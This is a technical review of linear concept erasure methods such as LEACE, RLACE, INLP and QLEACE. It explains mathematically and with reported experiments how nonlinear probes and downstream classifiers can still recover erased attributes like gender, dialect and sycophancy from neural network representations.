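The proof builds one class for each region. Let $\iota_k(j)$ be $+1$ if region $j$ lies on the positive side of plane $k$ and $-1$ if it lies on the negative side. The weight vector for class $j$ is $\theta^*_j = \alpha\sum_k \iota_k(j)\,\theta_k$. For a point $x$ in region $j$ and any other region $m$, the difference between their scores is

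$$(\theta^*_j - \theta^*_m)^\top x = 2\alpha \sum_{k\ \text{separating}\ j\ \text{and}\ m} |\theta_k^\top x| > 0$$

Every point therefore gets its region's label, and the concept model only has to learn which concept value belongs to each region.

This construction needs one class per occupied region. The paper uses $K$ for both the number of planes and the number of classes, but two planes create four regions. In the four-cluster example, the planes are the two axes, and no two-class model recovers the concept. The theorem makes sense if $K$ is the number of regions.

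The premise fails if even one region contains mixed concept values. Real groups usually overlap, so a modest number of planes would not separate them perfectly. In a finite sample, however, enough planes can isolate almost any set of points, which makes the premise hold trivially. But a classifier built this way has memorised the sample, and its labels may be uninformative about new inputs. The theorem is informative when a small number of regions also satisfies the premise on held-out data.

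The label can leak the concept even when the premise holds only approximately. If the concept is balanced and 90% of the points in every region share that region's usual value, the label still predicts the concept with 90% accuracy and carries 0.53 bits of the concept's one bit of information. How many regions a real concept needs, and how pure they are, are empirical questions.

Good accuracy-based guardedness does not rule out a multiclass leak either. Suppose 20 equally common points lie on a line and the concept alternates between neighbours. The best single cut-off predicts the concept correctly 55% of the time, so Proposition 4.4 limits a binary classifier's gap to 0.2. A softmax classifier with 20 classes can give each point its own label, which reveals the concept completely and produces a gap of 2, the largest possible.

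### A label followed by a second classifier is a small neural network

The downstream classifier and the concept model together compute

$$g(x) = c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[k = \arg\max_{j}\,(\theta_j^\top x + \phi_j)\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is a neural network with one hidden layer of $K$ units. Exactly one unit is active for each input, and $v_k$ is the weight that the concept model gives to it. In the three-class example, "high" and "low" have the same weight, so the network effectively tests whether $|x_1+x_2|$ is large. Two ReLU units could do the same.

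Theorem 3.4 is thus compatible with the guarantee that *LEACE* proves. *LEACE* acknowledges in a footnote that softmax probabilities can leak the concept to another classifier that takes them as input, but notes that this setup is not linear. That is true, but it offers little reassurance to a company that uses the classifier, because the nonlinear step is simply choosing a label. Anyone who compares how often women and men receive each label is measuring the same association that the concept model uses.

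The same point applies to amnesic probing, in which an experimenter might erase part of speech from a language model's final vectors. Choosing the most probable word is still a multiclass decision over the whole vocabulary, so the chosen words can depend on part of speech even if no linear predictor can recover it from the vectors.

### Leakage from BERT's representations of biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested binary and multiclass leakage on the Bias in Bios dataset. They computed BERT's final vector for each biography and reduced it to 256 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then erased gender with RLACE. The training set had 255,710 biographies, and they measured leakage on held-out ones.

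The researchers compared two kinds of downstream classifier. An *ordinary* classifier is trained to predict occupations, and a concept model is then trained to predict gender from its output. An *adversarial* classifier is trained jointly with the concept model, and it is trained only to produce labels that reveal gender, which have no connection with occupations. During training it passes on soft probabilities, because an argmax has no useful gradient. The researchers switched to hard labels afterwards, and this did not increase the loss.

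For the binary tests, they drew 15 random pairs of occupations, including physician and nurse, and professor and attorney. RLACE guards against ordinary log-linear models, but Theorem 3.2 concerns discretised ones, so they applied the discretisation after training and repeated the measurement for different values of $\delta$. Averaged over the pairs, the original vectors carried the most gender information. The adversarial labels leaked less, but still some, and the labels from ordinary occupation classifiers leaked much less than those.

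The paper again attributes the result to RLACE's imperfect generalisation, but an adversarial cut-off could also be the cause. The four clusters show that such a cut-off can reveal part of a concept even when ordinary log-linear guardedness is exact. The experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

The multiclass tests used adversarial classifiers with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 labels. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. With four labels, the combined network has only about a thousand weights, compared with 257 for a linear probe on the same vectors. Memorisation cannot explain the leak, since it appears on held-out biographies. BERT's representations seem to be close enough to a K-Voronoi distribution, with a small $K$, for the theorem to matter in practice.

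This worst-case result shows that a few linear boundaries can sort the erased vectors by gender, but nothing about training a classifier to predict occupation favors those boundaries. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that a strong adversarial leak does not mean ordinary classifiers would leak as much. For more than two labels, they report only adversarial results, so their experiment does not show how much an ordinary classifier with 28 occupations would leak.

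### Ordinary occupation labels

Evidence about such a classifier comes from *LEACE*, which used the same biographies and the final layer of BERT. Belrose and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict all the occupations and measured the gap in true positive rates between women and men for each occupation $y$. They combined the gaps over the set $C$ of occupations by taking the root mean square:

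$$\mathrm{GAP}^{\mathrm{TPR,RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C}\big(\mathrm{GAP}^{\mathrm{TPR}}_{y}\big)^2}$$

| Occupation classifier | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| On the original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| On the erased vectors, before refitting | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| On the erased vectors, after refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The contrast with refitting implies that the middle row uses weights learned before erasure. Refitting raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points but undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. A company that trains its classifier after erasing gender should therefore expect a gap closer to 0.158 than to 0.084.

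Theory also suggests that the refitted figure is more informative about linear erasure in general. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, compared projections that remove the same directions but differ in where they map what remains. They proved that a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after any of these projections, because an invertible linear map connects the versions of the erased data and refitting can absorb that map into the weights.

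For a binary concept, LEACE and mean projection remove the same direction, so without regularisation they would lead to the same refitted classifier and the same gap. Before refitting, the choice of projection matters because the classifier's fixed weights give different outputs on the two erased representations. The gap of 0.084 therefore depends partly on how LEACE fills in the removed direction, and not only on the absence of linear gender information.

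### What the true-positive-rate gap measures

The gap in true positive rates compares women and men who have the same true occupation, so it doesn't measure how much the predicted labels reveal about gender overall. A perfect occupation classifier would have a gap of zero, but its labels would reveal as much about gender as the true occupations do. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) makes the same distinction for representations. If a representation has the same distribution for both groups within each outcome class, true positive rates are equal, but the groups' overall distributions can still differ.

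Linear erasure targets the overall difference, and removing it can leave a difference within occupations, as it did within diagnoses in the chest X-rays. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when the task and the concept are binary and correlated with each other, any linear score that still separates the task classes on average must differ between the concept groups, either overall or within a task class.

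A numerical example shows that erasure can even create such a difference. Suppose women and men are equally common, and 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. Within each gender, nurses score 2 units higher on average than others, and the scores in each subgroup are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Without erasure, women and men in the same job have the same average score, so women score higher overall only because more of them are nurses. To make the overall means of women and men equal while keeping the 2-unit gap, erasure must lower every woman's score by 1.2 relative to a man in the same job. In the table, the cut-off is 1 without erasure and 0.4, the shared mean, with it.

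| | Without erasure | With equal overall means |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of female nurses | 2 | 0.8 |
| Average score of male nurses | 2 | 2 |
| Average score of women in other jobs | 0 | −1.2 |
| Average score of men in other jobs | 0 | 0 |
| Female nurses labelled as nurses | 84% | 66% |
| Male nurses labelled as nurses | 84% | 95% |
| All women labelled as nurses | 70% | 54% |
| All men labelled as nurses | 30% | 46% |

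Erasure narrows the gap between the two groups' overall rates from 40 percentage points to about 7, but it widens the gap in true positive rates from zero to 29 points, to women's disadvantage. The classifier therefore becomes more biased as measured by true positive rates but less biased as measured by overall rates. Erasers that also preserve the covariance with the task, such as Holsteg and colleagues' method, cannot avoid this conflict, because the proof applies to any eraser that equalises the means.

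The remaining gap in the biographies is therefore not, by itself, a measure of how much gender information the classifier recovered. But overcorrection of this kind is probably not its main source. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women was 0.867 before erasure and 0.392 on the erased vectors, before refitting. The classifier thus still tended to favour women in occupations where women are common, while overcorrection would push in the other direction. *LEACE* reports no such correlation for the refitted classifier.

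The root mean square also does not show the direction of each gap, and it weights every occupation equally, so the gap for rappers counts as much as the gap for professors, even though the dataset has far fewer rappers. Because the gaps are squared, random error in the gaps for small occupations tends to raise the result.

Results from a nonlinear eraser suggest that the true-positive-rate gap and demographic parity can also change by quite different amounts on real data. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports both for occupation predictions from frozen BERT vectors of the biographies. Erasure reduced the true-positive-rate gap by about 70%, from 0.157 to 0.046, but reduced the measure of demographic parity by only 28%, from 0.0204 to 0.0147. The true-positive-rate gap before erasure was 0.198 in *LEACE*, so the two experiments are not a controlled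 comparison of linear and nonlinear erasure.

### Readers who also know the true task label

An auditor who computes true positive rates knows the true occupation as well as the classifier's output. An attacker might know it too, and can then sometimes recover the concept even from erased vectors that contain no information about it on their own. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* demonstrates this with two independent coin flips, one for the task label and one for the concept, and an erased representation that records only whether the two match.

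The four clusters can be turned into the same case. Suppose an eraser deletes $x_1$ and keeps $x_2$. The concept is whether the two signs agree, and $x_2$ is independent of it, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy from $x_2$ alone. But if the task label is the sign of $x_1$, anyone with both the label and the erased vector can compare the signs and determine the concept with certainty. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the label adds information that the erased vector lacks.

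## Where the concept remains and how a nonlinear function reads it

Linear erasure makes the class means equal but leaves most other differences between the classes intact. One class may spread more widely than the other, stretch in a different direction or form different clusters. A nonlinear function recovers the concept by turning such a difference into a difference between means. One ReLU layer is often enough to do this, even with random weights.

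### What LEACE leaves unchanged

The *moments* of a distribution describe its shape in increasing detail. The first moment is the mean, and the second moments are the average products of two coordinates, $\mathbb{E}[X_i X_j]$. Once the class means are equal, the second moments differ between classes exactly when the covariance matrices do, meaning the classes spread differently in some direction. Third moments, the average products of three coordinates, reflect how lopsided the distribution is. The equal-means theorem concerns only the first moment.

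The formula for LEACE contains a matrix $P$, which projects onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. Here $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance matrix between the representation and the concept. If the class means are already equal, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero, so $P$ is zero too and

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,0\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]) = x$$

LEACE then returns every vector unchanged, even if a nonlinear probe could easily recover the concept. Applying LEACE a second time to the same data therefore has no effect.

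If the means differ, LEACE applies the same map $r(x) = Ax + b$ to every input. The covariance matrix of class $k$ changes from $\Sigma_k$ to $A\Sigma_k A^\top$, so the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices becomes $A(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0)A^\top$. For a binary concept, $A$ removes only one direction. If this difference had full rank for BERT's 768-dimensional vectors before LEACE, its rank would still be at least 766 afterward.

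The classes keep even more of their shape if the eraser can use each input's concept label. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group of LEACE's first author, derives the best edit for this case, called Oracle LEACE:

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])$$

For an input in class $j$, the subtracted term is the difference between the mean of class $j$ and the overall mean. Every input in a class therefore shifts by the same vector, so the class's covariance and higher central moments don't change.

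### Two classes that differ only in spread

Suppose two classes are equally common and the representation is a single, normally distributed number. Both classes have mean 0, but the variance is 1 in class 0 and 9 in class 1. No linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss. But the two probability densities $p_0$ and $p_1$ differ:

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \frac{4}{9}x^2 - \log 3$$

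This is positive when $|x|$ is above about 1.57, so the best rule is to guess class 1 there and class 0 otherwise. The rule correctly classifies 88% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, or 74% overall. A single cut-off on $x$ classifies at most 62% correctly.

Now pass $x$ through one ReLU unit. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, x)] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma$$

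The unit's average output is therefore 0.40 in class 0 and 1.20 in class 1. These means differ, so a logistic regression on the next layer beats a constant guess. Its accuracy can't exceed 62%, because the unit sets all negative values to zero and a cut-off on the rest is a cut-off on $x$. With a second unit, $\max(0, -x)$, a linear probe can use $|x|$, as in the toy example with groups A and B, and reach the full 74%.

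The same thing happens in higher dimensions with almost any weights. Consider a ReLU unit that computes $w^\top x + b$ before it cuts off negative values. If the classes are normal and share a mean, this score has the same mean $m$ in both classes, but its standard deviation in class $k$ is $s_k = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_k w}$. The average output of the unit is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s_k) + s_k\,\varphi(m/s_k)$$

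where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. The derivative of this expression with respect to $s_k$ is $\varphi(m/s_k)$, which is always positive, so the class that spreads more widely along $w$ has the higher average output. If the covariance matrices differ at all, almost every random choice of $w$ gives the classes different spreads. The effect is strongest when $m$ is near zero. If $m$ is many standard deviations from zero, the unit is nearly always on or nearly always off, and it behaves like a linear function.

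### Small differences in many dimensions

Differences in variance much smaller than ninefold are enough if they occur in many coordinates. Suppose each of $d$ independent coordinates has variance 1 in class 0 and 1.2 in class 1. The squared length of the vector, $\sum_i x_i^2$, then averages $d$ in class 0 and $1.2d$ in class 1. The gap between these averages grows as $d$, while the standard deviation of the squared length grows only as $\sqrt{d}$.

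| Number of coordinates | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 768 | 96% |

A ReLU layer can't compute squares exactly, but with two units per coordinate it can compute $\sum_i |x_i|$. With 768 coordinates, thresholding this sum still gives the correct label about 95% of the time. Coordinates in a real network are correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent coordinates would. A probe must also learn from a limited sample which coordinates matter.

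### Classes that stretch in different directions

Two classes can also have the same variance in every coordinate but different correlations between coordinates. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, and their correlation is 0.8 in class 0 and −0.8 in class 1. Class 0 forms a cloud that stretches along the rising diagonal, and class 1 forms one along the falling diagonal. Neither coordinate carries any information about the class on its own, because its distribution is the same in both. Their product does:

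$$\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)} = \frac{40}{9}\,x_1 x_2$$

The best rule is therefore to guess class 0 when the two coordinates have the same sign, which is right 80% of the time. The four-cluster example is the extreme case, where $x_1x_2$ is always 1 in one class and −1 in the other.

A product is a difference of two squares, $x_1x_2 = \frac{1}{4}\big((x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\big)$. A ReLU layer can replace the squares with absolute values, which takes four units. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* gives the result:

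$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|a+b| - |a-b|\big) = \frac{ab}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

This "compressed product" has the same sign as $ab$, so a linear probe on the four units can apply the best rule exactly. The units' means also differ between classes, as they did when only the spread differed. The sum $x_1+x_2$ has a variance of 3.6 in class 0 and 0.4 in class 1, so $\max(0, x_1+x_2)$ averages 0.76 in class 0 and 0.25 in class 1. The same work found covariances with different orientations in the DINOv2 image network after a LEACE edit.

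### How ReLU layers create hidden products

Real representations are likely to contain such products, because the ReLU layers that compute them produce products as a by-product. A single unit that reads two features $a$ and $b$ computes

$$\max(0, a+b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a + \max(|a|,|b|)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(b + \frac{ab}{\max(|a|,|b|)}\Big)$$

Let $b$ be the concept, here a number whose sign matters, and let $a$ be an independent feature, with both distributed symmetrically around zero. The first half of the expression has the same value for $b$ and $-b$, so it doesn't reveal the sign. The second half contains $b$ itself and the compressed product. A linear eraser removes $b$ but leaves the product, which is uncorrelated with $b$. If the sign of $a$ is also available elsewhere in the representation, a nonlinear function can combine it with the product to recover the sign of $b$.

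*Shaping & Monitoring* tested this in a small network with random, untrained weights and seven independent normal inputs. The network computed a 32-dimensional representation partly through a ReLU layer, and the researchers erased one input from it by removing the direction that correlated with that input. A linear probe could then recover nothing about the input, but an MLP explained 94% to 95% of its variance. The nonlinear code was therefore present without training, though training can strengthen such a code.

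The *Hermite expansion* explains why linear erasure misses a concept encoded as a product of two features. For normal inputs, any function with finite variance is a sum of uncorrelated polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. Linear probes and linear erasers act only on the concept's degree-one part. The product of two independent features has degree two, so it has no covariance with either feature. The expansion of a ReLU centred at zero contains degree one and every even degree, including degree two. For inputs that are not normal, parts of different degrees can be correlated, but the identity for $\max(0, a+b)$ still holds.

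### What normalisation layers remove

Transformer networks normalise their vectors between layers. One common method, RMSNorm, divides each vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Another, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates before doing the same division. Both then apply learned scaling factors. Before this scaling, every normalised vector has length $\sqrt{d}$.

If RMSNorm follows the erasure, it removes information that lies only in a vector's length. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.2, vectors from both classes point in every direction equally often, so they have the same distribution once normalised. The best accuracy with 768 coordinates then falls from 96% to 50%. But normalisation doesn't remove a difference in orientation. Dividing $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same positive number leaves the sign of their product unchanged, so the two diagonal clouds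 remain 80% separable.

Normalisation can even make a concept linearly readable again, because dividing by the length is nonlinear. In the earlier example with rare outliers, dividing each number by its absolute value keeps only the sign, which is negative for 90% of class 0 and positive for 90% of class 1. The class means change from zero to −0.8 and +0.8, and logistic regression now finds the cut-off at zero that it missed before.

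The order is different in concept scrubbing. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech after normalisation, just before each transformer block read the vector. The original vector's fixed length can then help a nonlinear function recover what was erased. If the eraser removes one direction, the erased vector determines a line that contains the original. Vectors of a fixed length lie on a sphere, and a line crosses a sphere at most twice, so at most two vectors could be the original.

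For example, suppose every vector has squared length 768, and an orthogonal projection removes a component that is always 1 in class 0 and always 3 in class 1. The remaining squared length is 767 in class 0 and 759 in class 1, so a nonlinear function that computes the length accurately enough can recover the class. A small trained probe might still miss this difference, which is only about 1% of the squared length. If the component were +2 in one class and −2 in the other, the remaining lengths would be equal and could not be used to recover the class.

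### Matching covariances as well

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the equal-means theorem to polynomial predictors. If all moments up to order $N$ are the same in every class, no polynomial predictor of degree $N$ beats a constant guess under any convex loss. The proof is the same as for linear predictors, because the average of a polynomial depends only on those moments. The converse holds for cross-entropy, so blocking every quadratic predictor requires equal means and covariance matrices across classes.

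Their method, QLEACE, moves each class to a shared mean and covariance with the smallest possible mean squared change. For class $i$, with mean $m_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$, the map is

$$T_i(x) = \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\bar{\Sigma}\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}(x - m_i) + \bar{m}$$

where $\bar{m}$ and $\bar{\Sigma}$ are the shared mean and covariance. In the one-dimensional example, the standard deviations are 1 and 3, and the best shared value is their average, 2. QLEACE doubles every number in class 0 and multiplies every number in class 1 by two thirds. Both classes then have the same normal distribution, so no probe of any kind can distinguish them.

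QLEACE needs the label of every input it edits. An eraser that applies one affine map to all inputs can rarely match the covariances without destroying much of the representation. In the one-dimensional example, multiplying by $a$ gives variances of $a^2$ and $9a^2$, which are equal only if $a$ is zero. Quirke and Belrose therefore also propose an approximate version, ALF-QLEACE, which first applies LEACE and then repeatedly removes the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average. *MANCE* uses a similar step, CovMatch, which removes two leading directions of covariance difference for a binary concept before applying a nonlinear eraser.

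Two normal distributions with equal means and covariances are identical, but other distributions can still differ. In the outlier example, the two classes have third moments of 72 and −72, but both have variance 9, so QLEACE would leave the data unchanged and the cut-off at zero would work as well as before.

Clusters can hide a concept from quadratic predictors completely. Suppose the eight corners of a cube, with coordinates of ±1, are equally common, and the concept is whether $x_1x_2x_3$ is positive. Within each class, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. But with $s = x_1+x_2+x_3$, three ReLU units can compute

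$$\max(0, s+3) - 2\max(0, s+1) + 2\max(0, s-1)$$

which is 2 when the product is positive and 0 when it is negative.

Matching a fixed list of moments cannot rule out such cases for all distributions. If every possible ReLU unit $\max(0, w^\top x - t)$ had the same average output in both classes, the classes would have identical distributions. This follows from the Cramér–Wold theorem, because the way the average changes with $t$ determines the full distribution of $w^\top x$. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) proposes an eraser that compares the classes' average values on a large set of nonlinear features and pushes their whole distributions towards each other, which the paper describes as a much stronger constraint than equal means.

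### Networks trained on quadratically erased images

Quirke and Belrose tested quadratic erasure by removing the class label from the pixels of three image collections and training new networks on the edited images. They measured how hard the label was to learn by the area under the curve of validation loss against the number of training images, where a larger area means slower learning. Besides using QLEACE and ALF-QLEACE, they adjusted the images directly by gradient steps until the class means and covariances nearly matched.

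The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each pixel standardised. MLP and LeNet are simple networks, while ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2 are more modern image networks.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient steps | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
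| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

QLEACE slowed the MLP most but made learning far easier for ConvNeXt V2. On images that had not been standardised, the loss of both modern networks stayed high at first, then dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the data and ended lower than on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this *backfiring*. QLEACE stretches each class differently, so pixel values that had the same limits in every class end up with different limits in each. A sufficiently expressive network can learn to identify the class from these limits.

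Backfiring therefore doesn't show how much class information the original images held beyond their means and covariances, because QLEACE may have added the information that the network used. ALF-QLEACE can't add class information, since it applies the same transformation to every image, but it leaves some of the covariance differences in place.

The gradient-based edits removed almost all quadratic information and caused no backfiring, yet they raised the difficulty for ConvNeXt V2 by only about 5%. This suggests that the network could rely largely on higher-order differences, although Quirke and Belrose caution that some quadratic information may have remained accessible. They conclude that quadratic erasers are unreliable and that LEACE is a more dependable way to make a feature harder to learn.

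## Experiments in which nonlinear probes recover erased concepts

A nonlinear probe trained on linearly erased vectors often predicts the concept almost as well as one trained on the original vectors. After LEACE linearly erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies, a small neural network still predicted it with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 99.4% on the original vectors. Recovery is weaker for some concepts and some language models, but the probes in those tests were small and had few training examples, so some of the weak results may be due to the probes rather than the vectors.

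### The first checks

*Null It Out*, the paper by Ravfogel and colleagues that introduced INLP, used the method to erase gender from GloVe vectors, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Before the erasure, a linear support vector machine separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. Afterwards its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units still reached 85.0%.

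The 2022 paper on RLACE used a similar MLP, with 128 hidden units. In the same year, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues adapted RLACE to nonlinear probes in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, using kernels, which let a linear method work on nonlinear features of the vectors. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, cite that work for the finding that a nonlinear probe can readily recover a linearly erased attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* concludes that INLP, RLACE and LEACE all fail against nonlinear adversaries.

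### Words, biographies and tweets

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* uses LEACE as a baseline on three datasets, and its probes have far more data than those in most other tests.

The first dataset contains 21,996 GloVe vectors, each with 300 dimensions. Each word is labelled "male-biased", "female-biased" or "neutral" according to its position along a gender direction in the vectors themselves. The second, Bias in Bios, contains 399,423 biographies, each represented by BERT's final vector. The third, DIAL, contains 176,000 tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English. Erasure researchers usually call this label "race", although Simai and colleagues point out that it is a proxy based on dialect. The tweets' vectors come from DeepMoji, a text network that the experimenters had trained further to classify sentiment.

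The probe was a standard MLP trained for up to 20 epochs. The table gives its accuracy, averaged over five runs, and the earlier INLP result from *Null It Out*.

| Representation | Concept | Eraser | Chance or majority baseline | Nonlinear probe before | Nonlinear probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words (2020) | Gender, two classes | INLP | 50% | not given | 85.0% |
| GloVe words | Gender, two classes | LEACE | 50% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
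| GloVe words | Gender, three classes | LEACE | 33.3% | 100.0% | 81.1% |
| BERT, biographies | Gender | LEACE | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| DeepMoji, tweets | Dialect | LEACE | 50% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

The scores are easier to compare as the share of above-baseline accuracy that survived erasure. For biographies, the probe was 45.9 points above the baseline before LEACE and 45.1 points above it afterward, so it kept 98% of its advantage. It kept 91% for tweets and 93% for words classed as male-biased or female-biased, but only 72% when neutral words were added as a third class. Since the probe still separated male-biased from female-biased words well, most of its new errors probably involved neutral words.

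LEACE removed one of 768 dimensions from the biography vectors, one of 300 from the tweet vectors, and two of 300 from the word vectors, where the erased concept had three classes. Because LEACE removed so few dimensions, a nonlinear classifier's accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.8% at predicting occupations and from 75.8% to 75.7% at predicting the sentiment of tweets.

The paper also reports the *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to learn how the two are related. For a sample of 100,000 biographies, LEACE raised it from 2,700 to 15,700 bits. The erasure had made gender harder to learn, which accuracy does not show because a probe with enough examples ended up almost as accurate as before.

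These lengths are more useful for ranking erasers than for measuring information. For the tweets, the length rose from 136,200 to 190,000 bits, but sending the roughly 160,000 training labels at one bit each, without the vectors, would take only about 160,000 bits. A code can be this inefficient if the probe makes many confident mistakes.

This comparison did not include RLACE. RLACE also hid gender from linear probes on the biographies by removing a single dimension, so there is little reason to expect that it leaves much less information about gender for a nonlinear probe to use than LEACE does.

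### Thirteen language models

*MANCE* covers more models and concepts, but with less data for each. The researchers took vectors from the middle layer of 13 language models, with between 0.5 billion and 27 billion parameters, and erased three concepts:

- *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with labels from a collection of test questions.
- *Gender*, from Bias in Bios.
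- *Safety*, whether a response to a user is safe, from a dataset of paired responses called PKU-SafeRLHF.

For each model and concept, they split 12,000 examples into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. The probe was a two-layer MLP with 128 hidden units, trained for at most 200 gradient steps. They trained it on the same examples they had used to fit the eraser, so LEACE left no linear difference for it to learn from. Scores well above the baseline therefore point to nonlinear information.

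Averaged over the models, the probe's accuracy after LEACE was 74.3% for gender (majority baseline 53.9%), 73.2% for safety (51.0%) and 69.3% for sycophancy (56.0%). Relative to the baselines, the probe recovered safety best, at 22 points above, followed by gender at 20 and sycophancy at 13. The results for eleven of the models show large differences between them.

| Model | Sycophancy (baseline) | Gender (baseline 53.9%) | Safety (baseline 51.0%) |
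|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.0% (55.0%) | 70.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0% (55.0%) | 82.2% | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.5% (67.5%) | 85.7% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.3% (54.3%) | 72.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.1% (56.9%) | 63.8% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 72.7% (55.1%) | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.1% (55.1%) | 70.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 61.3% (55.6%) | 53.9% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.6% (52.6%) | 70.0% | 68.6% |
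| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.6% (55.1%) | 88.9% | 83.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.0% (55.1%) | 85.1% | 82.5% |

Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B leaked heavily on all three concepts. Recovery of sycophancy varied most between models. The probe recovered it with 92.0% accuracy from Mistral-7B, but did no better than the baseline on any of the three Qwen models or on Gemma-3-4B. The sycophancy baselines differ between models, so the models were not all tested on the same labels, which may explain part of the variation.

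The relationship between model size and recovery varied by model family and concept. Within the Qwen family, gender recovery rose with size, from 70.9% to 85.7%. Gender recovery was lower in Gemma-2-9B (63.8%) than in Gemma-2-2B (72.2%), but sycophancy recovery was almost 11 points higher. In the Gemma-3 family, gender recovery was nearly the same in the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models.

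The effect of model size is also hard to separate from the difficulty of training the probe. The smallest model's vectors have 896 dimensions and the largest model's have 5,376, so the first layer of a probe with 128 hidden units has about 115,000 weights for the smallest model and 688,000 for the largest. Both probes had 7,200 training examples. A low score for a large model could mean that its vectors hold less nonlinear information, or that the probe needed more examples to find it.

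### Forty attributes of face photographs

The same researchers repeated the test on photographs from CelebA, using vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They erased each of 40 attributes in turn, with 1,200 photographs for training and 300 for testing.

On average, the nonlinear probe beat the majority baseline by only 6.4 points after LEACE and 5.5 points after INLP. After LEACE it came within half a point of the baseline for 16 of the 40 attributes, and after INLP for 26. But for some attributes, recovery was strong:

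| Attribute | Points above baseline after LEACE | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Male | 37.3 | 36.3 |
| Smiling | 30.3 | 22.3 |
| Heavy makeup | 25.0 | 26.0 |
| High cheekbones | 21.7 | 21.3 |

The results for these five attributes are not independent, because some of the attributes are strongly correlated in the training labels. "Wearing lipstick" has a correlation of 0.82 with "heavy makeup" and, in absolute value, 0.80 with "male". "Smiling" has a correlation of 0.69 with "high cheekbones". The table may therefore largely reflect two properties, gender presentation and facial expression.

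The attributes with no measured leakage include "bald", "mustache", "gray hair" and "wearing hat". These are uncommon in photographs of celebrities, so accuracy is a poor measure of recovery. A probe cannot beat the majority baseline by more than the share of the rarer class. If 5% of the people in the photographs wear hats, always guessing "no hat" is right 95% of the time, and a perfect probe is only 5 points better. A probe that recovers part of the information may show no gain. The average of 6.4 points therefore understates how much LEACE leaves behind for attributes that split the photographs more evenly.

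The test set is also small. With 300 photographs, each one changes the accuracy by a third of a point, and the standard error near 50% accuracy is almost 3 points. For "pointy nose", the probe scored 5 points below the baseline after LEACE, which has more to do with the probe than with the concept. Differences of 1 or 2 points between erasers mean little, but leaks of 20 to 40 points are far too large to be sampling error.

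### Removing more dimensions

INLP usually removes many more dimensions than LEACE, so it might leave less for a nonlinear probe to recover. On GloVe vectors, recovery was lower after INLP (85.0%) than after LEACE (96.3%), but the two results come from different papers that used different probes and sets of words.

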